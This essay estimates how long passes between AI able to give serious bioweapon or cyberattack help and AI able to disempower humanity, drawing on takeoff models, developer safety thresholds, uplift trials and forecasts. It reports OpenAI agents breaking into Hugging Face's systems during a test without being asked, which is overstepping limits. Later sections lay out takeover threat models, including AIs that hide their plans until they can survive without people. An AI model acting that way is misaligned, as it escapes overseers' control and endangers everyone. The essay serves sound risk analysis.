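# The time between AI that can cause serious harm and AI that could take over: what takeoff models and forecasts imply

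## What the interval is and how it can be calculated

Research on catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) deals largely with two dangers. One is misuse, in which a person uses an AI to cause serious harm, such as by making a biological weapon or bringing down a power grid. The other is takeover, in which AI systems with goals of their own take control of the future away from humanity. Takeover requires far more ability than misuse. An AI that can guide a determined amateur through the hard steps of growing a pathogen may still be unable to outmanoeuvre governments and armies, so the danger of misuse should arrive earlier. Forecasters rarely state how much earlier, though much of their work is relevant to the question.

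The interval is the time from the date AI passes the harm threshold to the date it passes the takeover threshold. An AI passes the harm threshold when it can give serious help with a mass-casualty weapon or a major cyberattack. A common measure of how serious the help is, called misuse uplift, is how much the AI raises a person's chance of success compared with the textbooks, search engines and colleagues the person already has. AI systems pass the takeover threshold when they could disempower humanity if they tried. If AI passed the harm threshold in 2026 and the takeover threshold in 2031, the interval would be five years. Researchers define both thresholds differently, and the length of the interval depends on which definitions are used.

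AI systems that pass the takeover threshold might wait before taking over, or never try. In the darker ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecaster Eli Lifland and several colleagues published in April 2025, AI becomes superintelligent in 2027 but kills almost everyone only in 2030. Lifland explained in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the AIs are in no hurry and first make sure that they could survive without people. In that scenario, the interval is at least two years longer if it ends at the takeover itself rather than at superintelligence.

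### The vocabulary of the models

Takeoff is the transition from AI that can do some human intellectual work to AI that is far better than people at all of it. Models of takeoff provide most of the evidence on how fast AI might go from being able to cause serious harm to being able to take over, and they measure that gap in a few standard ways.

Effective compute is the computation used to train a model, multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, estimated that, as of March 2025, training computation was growing by a factor of about 4.5 a year and algorithmic efficiency by a factor of about 3. Together, these increase effective compute by a little more than one order of magnitude (a factor of ten) each year.

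Time horizon measures an AI's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, keeps a running record called *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which defines the time horizon as the task length, in human expert working time, at which an AI succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take a human expert two hours, though the AI may finish them in minutes. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so the measure is somewhat relevant to cyberattacks but has very little relevance to biology.

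A third approach uses a series of milestones. The series below comes from the *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting model by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. The description of the Automated Coder comes from the group's 2026 update.

| Milestone | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | A leading AI company would sooner lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding |
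| Superhuman AI Researcher | AI can do all AI research, and human researchers are no longer necessary for it |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Superintelligence | AI is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks |

None of these milestones covers help with weapons or cyberattacks. They were designed to study how AI automates and speeds up AI research, and the modelers describe even the general-ability milestones as very rough translations from research ability. Two earlier models, the Full Takeoff Model and GATE, track the share of tasks that AI can automate, from 20% to 100%, and also leave out weapons. Most takeoff models have the same gap, so anyone estimating the interval has to infer it by deciding where each threshold belongs on such a scale.

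The word "uplift" can cause confusion because it has two meanings. In research on misuse, it means how much AI helps someone cause harm. The AI Futures Project uses it for the labor speed-up, meaning how much faster AI makes researchers or engineers. A labor speed-up of two is not direct evidence of whether an amateur could make a pathogen.

Forecasters start "takeoff" at different points. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, gives the classic definition as the time from artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost everything people can, to superintelligence. She finds both terms slippery, and notes that people who expect AGI within a year or two tend to mean a milder version of it, which lengthens the takeoff they forecast. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) starts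 takeoff later, at the Superhuman AI Researcher, and counts everything before that as "timelines". An AI could pass the harm threshold well before either starting point. Part of the interval would then fall before takeoff and part within it, so a published takeoff length can't be used as the length of the interval. Similarly, a lower harm threshold makes the interval start earlier and last longer, even if AI improves at the same speed.

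### Why the length matters

The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the distinction between state risk and step risk in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *State vs. step risk*, a reference page on the EA Forum, a state risk comes from remaining in some condition and builds up for as long as the condition lasts. Asteroid strikes are the usual example. A step risk, also called a transition risk, comes from passing into a new condition, and its size does not generally depend on how long the passage takes. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), an economics paper, also treats the two kinds of risk separately.

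Misuse during the interval is a state risk. Every year in which capable models are around gives somebody another chance to cause a catastrophe with one. Call the probability of such a catastrophe in any one year h. The probability of getting through the year safely is 1 − h, and the probability of getting through T years in a row is (1 − h)^T. The probability of at least one catastrophe is what remains:

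1 − (1 − h)^T

If the yearly risk h were 1%, an invented figure, the accumulated risk would be about 3% over three years and about 9.6% over ten. When the yearly risk is small, the accumulated risk grows almost in proportion to time, so an estimate of the interval that is wrong by a factor of three makes the accumulated risk wrong by nearly the same factor.

The formula assumes that h stays the same from year to year. Thorstad's *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* applies it to periods as long as a billion years, and a commenter on the essay objected that humanity may be in a short dangerous period followed by a much safer one. The yearly risk could also change within a few years. It could rise as open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, catch up with the most capable ones. It could fall as software makers patch their products and governments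 screen orders for dangerous DNA. A calculation can account for these changes by multiplying together each year's chance of safety and subtracting the result from 1. With hypothetical risks of 0.5%, 1% and 2% in successive years, the total risk is about 3.5%.

Bostrom leans towards the pessimistic case. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares humanity to a heart patient who can either live with a small daily risk of death or accept a larger one-time risk from surgery. He adds that the daily risk may rise while humanity waits, because systems just short of AGI could spread the ability to make new and deadlier bioweapons.

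Takeover is closer to a step risk, so a longer interval does not in itself increase it, and may reduce it if people use the extra years to learn how to control AI systems. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of safety research would reduce that chance by about one percentage point. On those guesses, delay reduces total existential risk as long as all other existential risks together add less than about 1% a year. McAleese calls his estimates very uncertain, and his break-even point can't be used to set an acceptable rate of misuse, because most misuse catastrophes would fall far short of ending humanity. But his model does show the tradeoff in a longer interval, which allows more safety research but also more time for other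 risks to cause harm.

The length of the interval also affects which danger deserves more attention. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the one-off risk of takeover is 10% and the yearly risk of a misuse catastrophe is 1%. Over three years, a misuse catastrophe is less than a third as likely as a takeover, but over about ten and a half years the two are equally likely. Even then the two risks would not be equally important, because a takeover would be far worse than most misuse catastrophes. But somebody dividing a budget between biodefence and AI control would still want to know whether the interval is closer to three years or to ten.

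People can go on misusing AI after it crosses the takeover threshold, until defences improve or an AI that serves human interests helps to provide them. The risk accumulated over the interval therefore includes only misuse before takeover becomes possible, and the full risk of misuse may be larger.

### Two traps in the arithmetic

Subtracting one date from another looks trivial. Forecasts, though, come as ranges of dates with probabilities, and people usually quote the median, the date with half the probability on either side. The median wait is in general not the median takeover date minus the median harm date. Three invented scenarios, all equally likely, are enough to show it:

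| | Harm date | Takeover date | Wait in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario A | 2026 | 2028 | 2 |
| Scenario B | 2027 | 2039 | 12 |
| Scenario C | 2030 | 2031 | 1 |
| Median | 2027 | 2031 | 2 |

Subtracting the median harm date from the median takeover date gives four years, but the median wait is two years. Using means avoids this mismatch, because the difference between the mean dates equals the mean wait, which is five years.

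McAleese makes a similar mistake in summarizing a 2014 survey of experts. The experts' median date for machines that could do most human professions was 2040, and they gave superintelligence a 10% chance of following within two years of that point and a 75% chance within thirty. McAleese's table lists this as "10% by 2042, 75% by 2070", which would be right only if the machines were certain to arrive in 2040. The survey question itself was good because the experts estimated the wait directly, so there was no need to subtract one date from another.

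This problem disappears if the harm threshold has a settled date, perhaps because AI has already crossed it. Subtracting a fixed year shifts every takeover date, and therefore the median, by the same amount. The median and mean can still differ, so it is necessary to choose between them. For example, if takeover dates of 2027, 2029 and 2040 are equally likely and the count starts in 2026, the intervals are 1, 3 and 14 years, with a median of 3 and a mean of 6.

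Both figures are correct, but they suit different purposes. The median is better for stating when the takeover threshold is as likely as not to have been crossed. It understates accumulated risk, because the long waits contribute most of the danger. At 1% a year, the risks over waits of 1, 3 and 14 years average 5.7%. The formula gives only 3% for the median wait, but 5.9% for the mean wait. Real forecasts have similarly long tails. Lifland's December 2025 distribution for the Automated Coder had its median in mid-2032 and its 90th percentile in 2085. However, the mean wait is infinite if a forecaster gives any probability to the takeover threshold never being crossed. It is safest to calculate the risk for each possible wait and average the risks.

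The other mistake is to ignore the correlation between the two dates. The same things that bring the harm threshold closer, such as more computing power and better algorithms, also bring the takeover threshold closer. Suppose progress is either fast, with a harm date of 2026 and a takeover date of 2029, or slow, with 2030 and 2033. The wait is three years in both cases. If someone has only the two separate lists of dates and pairs them at random, a quarter of the pairs give a wait of seven years, and another quarter put the takeover date a year before the harm date, which is implausible. The mean is still three years, but the spread comes entirely from the pairing. Combining one group's harm date with another group's takeover date runs the same risk, and the two groups may also disagree about how fast AI is improving in general.

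Faster progress can shorten the interval as well as make it start sooner. In the AI Futures Project's model, simulations that reach the early milestones sooner also tend to have a faster takeoff. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, doubts that this holds in reality. He argues that if the early milestones come late, the world will have accumulated vast amounts of computing power by then, and takeoff could be extremely fast. If he is right, a late start would come with a short interval, and a forecaster who moved both dates back by the same number of years would overestimate the interval.

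### From thresholds to years

Calculating the interval requires a start date, an end date, and an estimate of how fast AI improves between them. The start is the date when an AI first gave serious help, or will first give it, so we have to choose what counts as serious help. For the end, we have to choose the level of ability at which takeover becomes possible and match it to something forecasters track, such as superintelligence. Both choices require judgement and can't be derived from a takeoff model.

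In the simplest case, the interval is the distance between the two thresholds divided by the speed of AI progress, which takeoff models estimate. Suppose, for illustration, that the takeover threshold is three orders of magnitude of effective compute above the harm threshold. At the pace of March 2025, a little over tenfold a year, AI would cross that distance in just under three years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* projects that limits on power, chips and data will slow the average to about fivefold a year over the following decade. At that rate, the same distance would take a little over four years.

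Simple division works only if the rate is constant. A software feedback loop, in which AI improves the algorithms of its successors, which then improve algorithms even faster, would increase the rate without needing more chips. If the loop is strong enough, each order of magnitude takes less time than the last, so dividing by the initial rate overestimates the interval.

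## When AI becomes able to give serious weapons or cyber uplift

When the interval starts depends on what counts as evidence of serious help. The evidence could be a developer applying safeguards because it cannot rule out that a model is dangerous, a controlled trial comparing what people achieve with and without a model, or a case of someone using AI to cause great harm. For biological weapons, developers began taking precautions in May 2025, but a large laboratory trial that summer found no clear effect, and nobody has publicly documented a mass-casualty attack using AI. The evidence on cyberattacks is stronger, and most of it dates from 2026.

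### What the companies count as serious help

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each publish a policy that describes which abilities would make a model dangerous and what the company would do about them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one threshold for known chemical and biological weapons and a higher one for new ones. Anthropic's system cards, the test reports that accompany new models, call these CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain a known weapon and use it to catastrophic effect. It reaches CB-2 if it can help a well-funded team design and use a new weapon for which the team would otherwise need one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The new weapon would have to threaten harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

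OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical, for each type of danger. In biology and chemistry, High means that a model could meaningfully help someone with basic relevant training create a known threat. Critical means that it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole process on its own. In cybersecurity, a High model removes bottlenecks for attackers, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. A Critical model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

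Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "Critical Capability Levels" for Google DeepMind's models. A model reaches the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if its help to people with low to medium resources would add to the harm Google expects on a severe scale. In April 2026 Google added a lower "Tracked" level for attacks that would do significant but not severe harm.

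| Threshold | Who gets help | With what | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with basic technical training | Making or obtaining, and using, known chemical or biological weapons | Not stated |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | A well-funded team | Designing and using new weapons | Hiring a leading specialist, with only the best AI of 2023 |
| OpenAI, High, biology and chemistry | People with basic relevant training | Creating known threats | The tools of 2021 |
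| OpenAI, Critical, biology and chemistry | Experts, or nobody if the AI works alone | Developing new threats, or completing the whole process | Not stated |
| OpenAI, High, cyber | Attackers in general | Automating operations or the discovery of useful flaws | Existing bottlenecks |
| OpenAI, Critical, cyber | Nobody, since the AI works alone | Attacking well-defended systems | Not stated |
| Google, weapons | People with low to medium resources | Attacks on a severe scale | No generative AI |
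| Google, cyber | Not specified | High-impact cyberattacks | No generative AI |

The choice of baseline strongly affects whether a model crosses a threshold. If each new model helps an amateur slightly more than the one before, evaluators who compare each model only with its predecessor might never find a dangerous step, even if the combined gain since 2021 is large. A fixed baseline avoids this problem. It also means that a model can cross a threshold while adding little to what other available models already offer.

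None of the policies puts a number on "significant" or "meaningful" help, so two careful evaluators could look at the same results and disagree. Anthropic's table of thresholds has no entry for cyberattacks, so its system cards report cyber test scores without a verdict on whether a model has crossed a threshold. According to its list of policy versions, Anthropic also revised its threshold for new weapons on 26 May 2026. Its CB-2 judgements before and after that date are therefore based on slightly different definitions.

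The interval starts at the harm threshold, which CB-1, OpenAI's High level and Google's Critical levels match most closely. CB-2 and OpenAI's Critical level require more capable AI, so using them would start the interval later.

### When the companies acted

The earliest official date is May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. According to the model's *System card* (2025), Anthropic's tests could not rule out that Opus 4 would give serious help with biological weapons. Anthropic therefore released it under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of safeguards that includes filters on dangerous conversations and better protection against theft of the model.

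OpenAI followed within two months. In June 2025 it announced that its models were approaching the High level for biology, and in July it applied the High safeguards to ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can do tasks on a computer. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe biological harm, and called the decision a precaution. In February 2026 it deployed the first model that it treated as High for cybersecurity.

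These dates show when a company stopped being confident that a model was safe without extra protection. That can happen well before models become dangerous, because a cautious company acts while its evidence is still ambiguous. It can also happen afterward, if the tests miss something.

Anthropic's language became firmer during 2026. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the April system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists CB-1 as "likely crossed". In July, Anthropic still wrote that it "treats" Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 abilities. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, Anthropic judges that the model has those abilities and could meaningfully help somebody with a basic technical background make a known weapon. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards, and Fable, the version for general use, blocks much of this help.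 A model can therefore cross an ability threshold while most users still can't use that ability, so the delay before dangerous models become widely available is a separate matter.

It has become harder to judge whether models fall short of the CB-2 threshold. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 did, but called this a "much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September, it reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". MCNAIR, an outside group that reviewed the September decision, found that the decision depended mostly on tests in which people worked with the model and found its strategic judgement, ideas and technical guidance inadequate. Such tests are informative, but they are slow and their results depend on who takes part.

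In November, Anthropic again concluded that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher threshold. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed, but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page says that people could misuse models at the level of Mythos Preview to create cyberattacks or dangerous weapons.

### What happened when novices tried

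The developers' biology judgements rely mostly on written tests and expert opinion. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested in a laboratory whether AI models help novices do biology work. They randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 could use only the internet.

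The participants worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions. Their five tasks together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a harmless virus that researchers use in gene therapy. They had a fully equipped laboratory and were told the goal of each task, but had to work out the methods and materials themselves. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

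The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The AI group did better on other measures, with higher success rates in four of the five tasks. In cell culture, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, a difference just short of statistical significance, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of these, the share of participants who reached the step was larger in the AI group. When they pooled the results in a statistical model, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% credible interval, the range with a 95% chance of containing the true effect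 under the model, ran from 0.74 to 2.62. So AI may have reduced the novices' chance of success, or it may have more than doubled it.

In the recorded conversations, AI models explained cell culture well but often gave wrong sequences and materials for the DNA task. Novices have trouble noticing such mistakes, which may be why the benefit was modest. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, the people who had AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that they were at a disadvantage.

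The trial is a fairly direct check on the precautions of May 2025, because the models available to participants included Claude Opus 4 with its safety filters switched off. The results make a very large effect on novices unlikely, but the trial could easily have missed a moderate one. The researchers had designed the trial for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Far fewer people succeeded, which left the trial with only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

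Participants also did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the separate tasks into one process, as a real project would require, and the DNA task was easier than real work of its kind. These differences make it hard to say how the results would apply to an attacker, and Hong and colleagues warn against using the results as a worst-case estimate. The models tested are also well over a year old, and participants had only four hours of training in how to use them.

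People with more training may benefit more, since they can ask better questions and catch errors. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports a later trial in which 33 PhD-level biologists wrote plans for a catastrophic biological scenario. Those with AI scored an average of 0.64 out of 1, against 0.37 for those with only the internet. The difference was statistically significant, though the graders judged none of the plans fully workable. This is stronger evidence of uplift than the novice trial provides, but it concerns planning, not laboratory work. AI has helped novices far more on computer-based biology tests, where it made them about four times as accurate, than at the laboratory bench. Neither the planning trial nor these tests can replace a repeat of the laboratory trial with 2026 models.

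### What experts expected

Forecasters have been wrong about this threshold in both directions. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records, about the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert put this risk at 0.3% for 2028, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments.

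Most participants expected AI to reach that level only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025, within months of the survey. METR reports that, on the same kind of question, o3 did better than 94% of virologists in their own specialties. The experts surveyed associated this ability with a fivefold rise in risk, and most of them expected it at least five years too late.

The two estimates give a rough value for h, the yearly risk of misuse in the formula for accumulated risk. Subtracting 0.3% from 1.5% leaves 1.2% a year, so the extra risk is about 3.6% over three years and 11% over ten. Safeguards would greatly reduce this risk. In a scenario where AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25%, but at only 0.4% if AI companies prevented users from bypassing their safeguards and the law required DNA suppliers to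 screen customers and orders. The extra risk would then be about 1% over ten years.

However, the step to 1.5% probably hasn't happened just because o3 passed the test. In or after August 2025, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed another 77 forecasters for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. By then AI had matched the virologists, yet the median forecast for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was still 0.3%. The comparison is loose because the panels were different and the second survey also counted outbreaks that cost a trillion dollars. Still, it suggests that forecasters did not treat the test result as proof of danger.

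Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters to predict the results of the novice trial before seeing them. This time the forecasts were too high. The median forecast was that 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, about five times the actual figure. The virologists were the furthest off, at 40%. After seeing the results, the forecasters who answered a second survey lowered their median estimate of outbreak risk from 0.3% to 0.2%.

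AI passed the written test much sooner than experts expected, but helped novices in the laboratory much less than they expected. A start date based on benchmark scores will therefore be too early if practical help is what matters. The forecasters also expected practical help to grow slowly. They predicted that 7% of an AI group would succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030. They thought that a result of 25% with AI and 5% without would raise the yearly outbreak risk from 0.3% to 0.7%. If that result marks serious help and the forecasts are right, AI will cross the harm threshold for biology after 2030. But experts greatly underestimated AI on the virology test, so it would be unwise to rely on so late a date.

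### The evidence on cyberattacks

Cyber ability is easier to test because an AI can attack real software in a closed environment. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and at first gave access only to partners who would use it for defence. Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Claude Mythos* that a public release would have given attackers previously unknown flaws in essentially all major software.

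In one of Anthropic's tests, models tried to turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Mythos Preview also solved 73% of the expert-level hacking challenges set by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The institute then tried it on a simulated company network in which a complete takeover requires 32 steps, about 20 hours of work for a human expert. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had done. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result does not establish that the model could take over a well-protected company's network.

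Mythos Preview has also found weaknesses in cryptography. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) describes how the model, working with one researcher, found an attack on HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures designed to resist quantum computers. The attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. Experts had reviewed the scheme for two years without finding the attack, while the model needed 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so no working system was at risk. The attack is stronger evidence that AI can discover new weaknesses than that an ordinary criminal could use AI to cause harm.

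In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical level. By 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it had concluded that Astra had done so. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into attacks. Because Astra's training data might have included some of those flaws, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In trials with experts, it found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and built working attacks from them.

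When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cyber abilities (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick models into forbidden cyber work, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, a determined attacker can keep trying, and a refusal rate does not measure how much useful help gets through.

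AI has also been involved in real intrusions. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had succeeded in a small number of cases. In 2026, OpenAI's agents, while taking a cybersecurity test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had asked them to, so this was more a failure of control than misuse, but it shows that AI can break into systems outside a laboratory. Neither incident did nearly as much damage as a prolonged power cut or the failure of a hospital network would.

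### Why cyber and biology give different dates

Whether serious uplift comes first in biology or in cyber depends on which evidence is used. Developers applied safeguards for biology in 2025 and for cyber in February 2026, but AI has demonstrated more ability in cyber.

An AI can carry out a cyberattack itself by writing code, running it, checking whether it works and trying again, often within minutes. The cyber tasks that AI can complete have also been getting longer. In biology, a person has to do much of the work by hand, with materials that may be hard to obtain, and a mistake may take days to show up. The novice trial illustrates how much can go wrong when a person tries to carry out good advice.

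Evaluators can also test cyber capabilities more directly than biological ones. They can let a model attack real software in a closed environment, but they cannot ethically let volunteers make a dangerous pathogen. For biology, they have to use harmless substitutes, written plans and expert judgement, which leave some doubt about how much the model would help with a real pathogen. A developer that fears a catastrophe will apply safeguards while that doubt remains, which helps explain why the official date for biology came so early.

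The possible harm also differs, because a pathogen can spread and kill on a scale that few cyberattacks could approach. Even a small chance of AI helping an amateur make one is therefore alarming. In cybersecurity, AI that helps attackers can also help defenders find and repair flaws. Google cites automated defence and society's ability to adapt as reasons its cyber threshold does not call for the strictest security. Strong results on hacking tests therefore do not directly imply a high yearly risk of catastrophe.

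### Candidate start dates

If a calculation needs one start date, 2026 has the best support. That year's cyber demonstrations are hard to dismiss, and by September Anthropic, which had previously been unable to rule out that its models could give serious biological help, judged that its model could. Starting in May 2025 would lengthen the interval by roughly a year. For biology, it is also defensible to say that AI has not reached this point yet, especially for someone who wants proof from a laboratory or an actual attack.

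| Start date | What happened | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | o3 had matched a top team of virologists | Written test |
| May 2025 | Anthropic could not rule out serious biological help from Claude Opus 4 | Precaution |
| July 2025 | OpenAI first applied its High safeguards for biology | Precaution |
| February 2026 | OpenAI deployed the first model that it treated as High for cyber | Developer's judgement |
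| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated takeover of a company network | Controlled cyber test |
| September 2026 | Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could help people with basic training make known weapons | Developer's judgement |
| September 2026 | OpenAI judged that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyber | Controlled tests and expert assessment |
| Not yet | A laboratory trial shows a large increase in novices' success | Hong and colleagues found no significant increase with mid-2025 models |
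| Not yet | AI can replace the rare experts needed for new weapons | Anthropic's judgement in November 2026, with the margin narrowing |
| Not yet | Somebody causes mass casualties with AI's help | No publicly documented case |

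## What would count as AI able to disempower humanity

It is harder to tell when AI could take over than when it could cause serious harm. Evaluators can watch a model break into a test network, but nobody can safely test whether AI systems could overpower humanity. Forecasters also use different thresholds for takeover ability, ranging from AI that can do AI research to AI that can run mines, chip factories and power stations without people.

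### Five possible finishing lines

The least demanding candidate is AI that can do all AI research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) place the Superhuman AI Researcher roughly at the point where a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers in the world without AI. Such an AI might know little about politics or war, but it could build successors that know a great deal about both. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) expects that to happen quickly.

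Top-Expert-Dominating AI is a stricter threshold. It could do the strategic, scientific and persuasive work that a takeover would require, but people would still do most of the physical work.

The traditional threshold for AI able to disempower humanity is superintelligence. Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* summarises the argument as made by Nick Bostrom, who imagines an AI that can hack software across the world, manipulate people and design powerful weapons that are quick and cheap to build. It would also plan well enough to avoid any takeover attempt that people might detect and stop.

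A different kind of threshold is AI that could overthrow a major government, which specifies an outcome but not the skills needed to achieve it. Patel (2026) treats this as roughly equivalent to superintelligence in *Paul Christiano*, a podcast interview with the head of the Alignment Research Center. Christiano has in mind AI that is much better than people at almost everything and that people would have very little chance of controlling. But a coup with help from inside the army might not require superintelligence, and AI that brought down one government would still face all the others.

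The most demanding threshold is AI that could keep its own hardware and power running without people. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) describes an AI population that could survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely without humans. In January 2026, Cotra thought this was plausible within five to ten years.

AI may not reach these thresholds in this order. If AI improves slowly while robots become cheap, automated factories and armies could arrive before AI matches top experts in every field. Forecasters also use the same word for different thresholds. Mowshowitz, for example, uses "superintelligence" for AI that can fully automate AI research, which the AI Futures Project would call a Superhuman AI Researcher.

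### Cotra's six milestones

The choice of definition can change a forecast by decades. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median date for AGI was 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition. Counted from 2023, the later date is almost four times as far away. Cotra (2026) writes in *Six milestones for AI automation* that if somebody expects powerful AI within a few years, a change of definition can easily double or triple their median time to reach it.

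She bases her own definitions on what would happen to a sector's output if all the people in it disappeared. In every major sector so far, output would fall to nothing. Tractors and harvesters have greatly increased farm yields, but without farmers they would stand idle. A sector reaches adequacy when machines could first keep producing something without people, however slowly. It reaches parity when losing the AIs would slow it more than losing all the people, even if people are still better at many subtasks. It reaches supremacy when removing the people would raise productivity. Chess has already reached this point, because adding a human partner to a chess program raises costs without improving its play.

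Cotra applies the three levels to AI research and to AI production, which covers everything involved in making and running AI, including chip factories, the makers of their equipment, and power plants.

| Milestone | Meaning | Date, as of April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI research adequacy | Without people, AIs would still make some progress in AI research | By about 2028 |
| AI research parity | Losing the AIs would slow AI research more than losing all the people | Early 2030 |
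| AI research supremacy | AI research would go faster without people | By about early 2031 |
| AI production adequacy | Without people, AIs and machines would still produce some chips, power and other inputs | Before mid-2032 |
| AI production parity | Losing the AIs would slow production more than losing all the people | Mid-2032 |
| AI production supremacy | Production would rise without people | After mid-2032 |

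The two parity dates are Cotra's medians, which Ryan Greenblatt quotes in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (Redwood Research). The other research dates follow from the intervals she describes, which are a couple of years until adequacy and up to a year between parity and supremacy. For production adequacy and supremacy, the table gives only the limits set by the order of the milestones.

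Cotra thought in April that AI research adequacy was very close and might already have arrived. It could easily go unnoticed, since no company would hand its research over to AIs that could barely do it. Parity would be more dramatic, because AI companies would effectively have millions of researchers instead of the thousands they have now.

The Superhuman AI Researcher is closer to parity than its name suggests. Lifland and colleagues compare AIs working without people to people working without AI, much as Cotra does, but they set a higher standard by comparing the AIs to the best researchers in the world.

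Small changes to the threshold within one sector may not matter much. Greenblatt gave a 30% chance of AI research parity by the end of 2028 and about 26% for full automation, which he defines as the point where firing all the human researchers would slow progress by only about 5%. Moving between sectors makes a larger difference. Cotra's medians put AI research parity a little under four years after a harm date of 2026, and AI production parity about six years after it.

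Cotra would probably now estimate both waits to be shorter. In November 2026, after METR found that AI progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, she wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) that a naive extrapolation implied superintelligence within a year.

Cotra writes on her blog Planned Obsolescence that by the last milestone, AI production supremacy, every country would depend entirely on an automated military, and AI systems could take over trivially if they wanted to. The takeover threshold therefore comes before that milestone, though how long before is disputed.

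### Could human-level AI be enough?

Karnofsky argued in 2022 that AI would not have to be smarter than people to defeat them, meaning to kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He considered whether AIs could win, not why they would attack.

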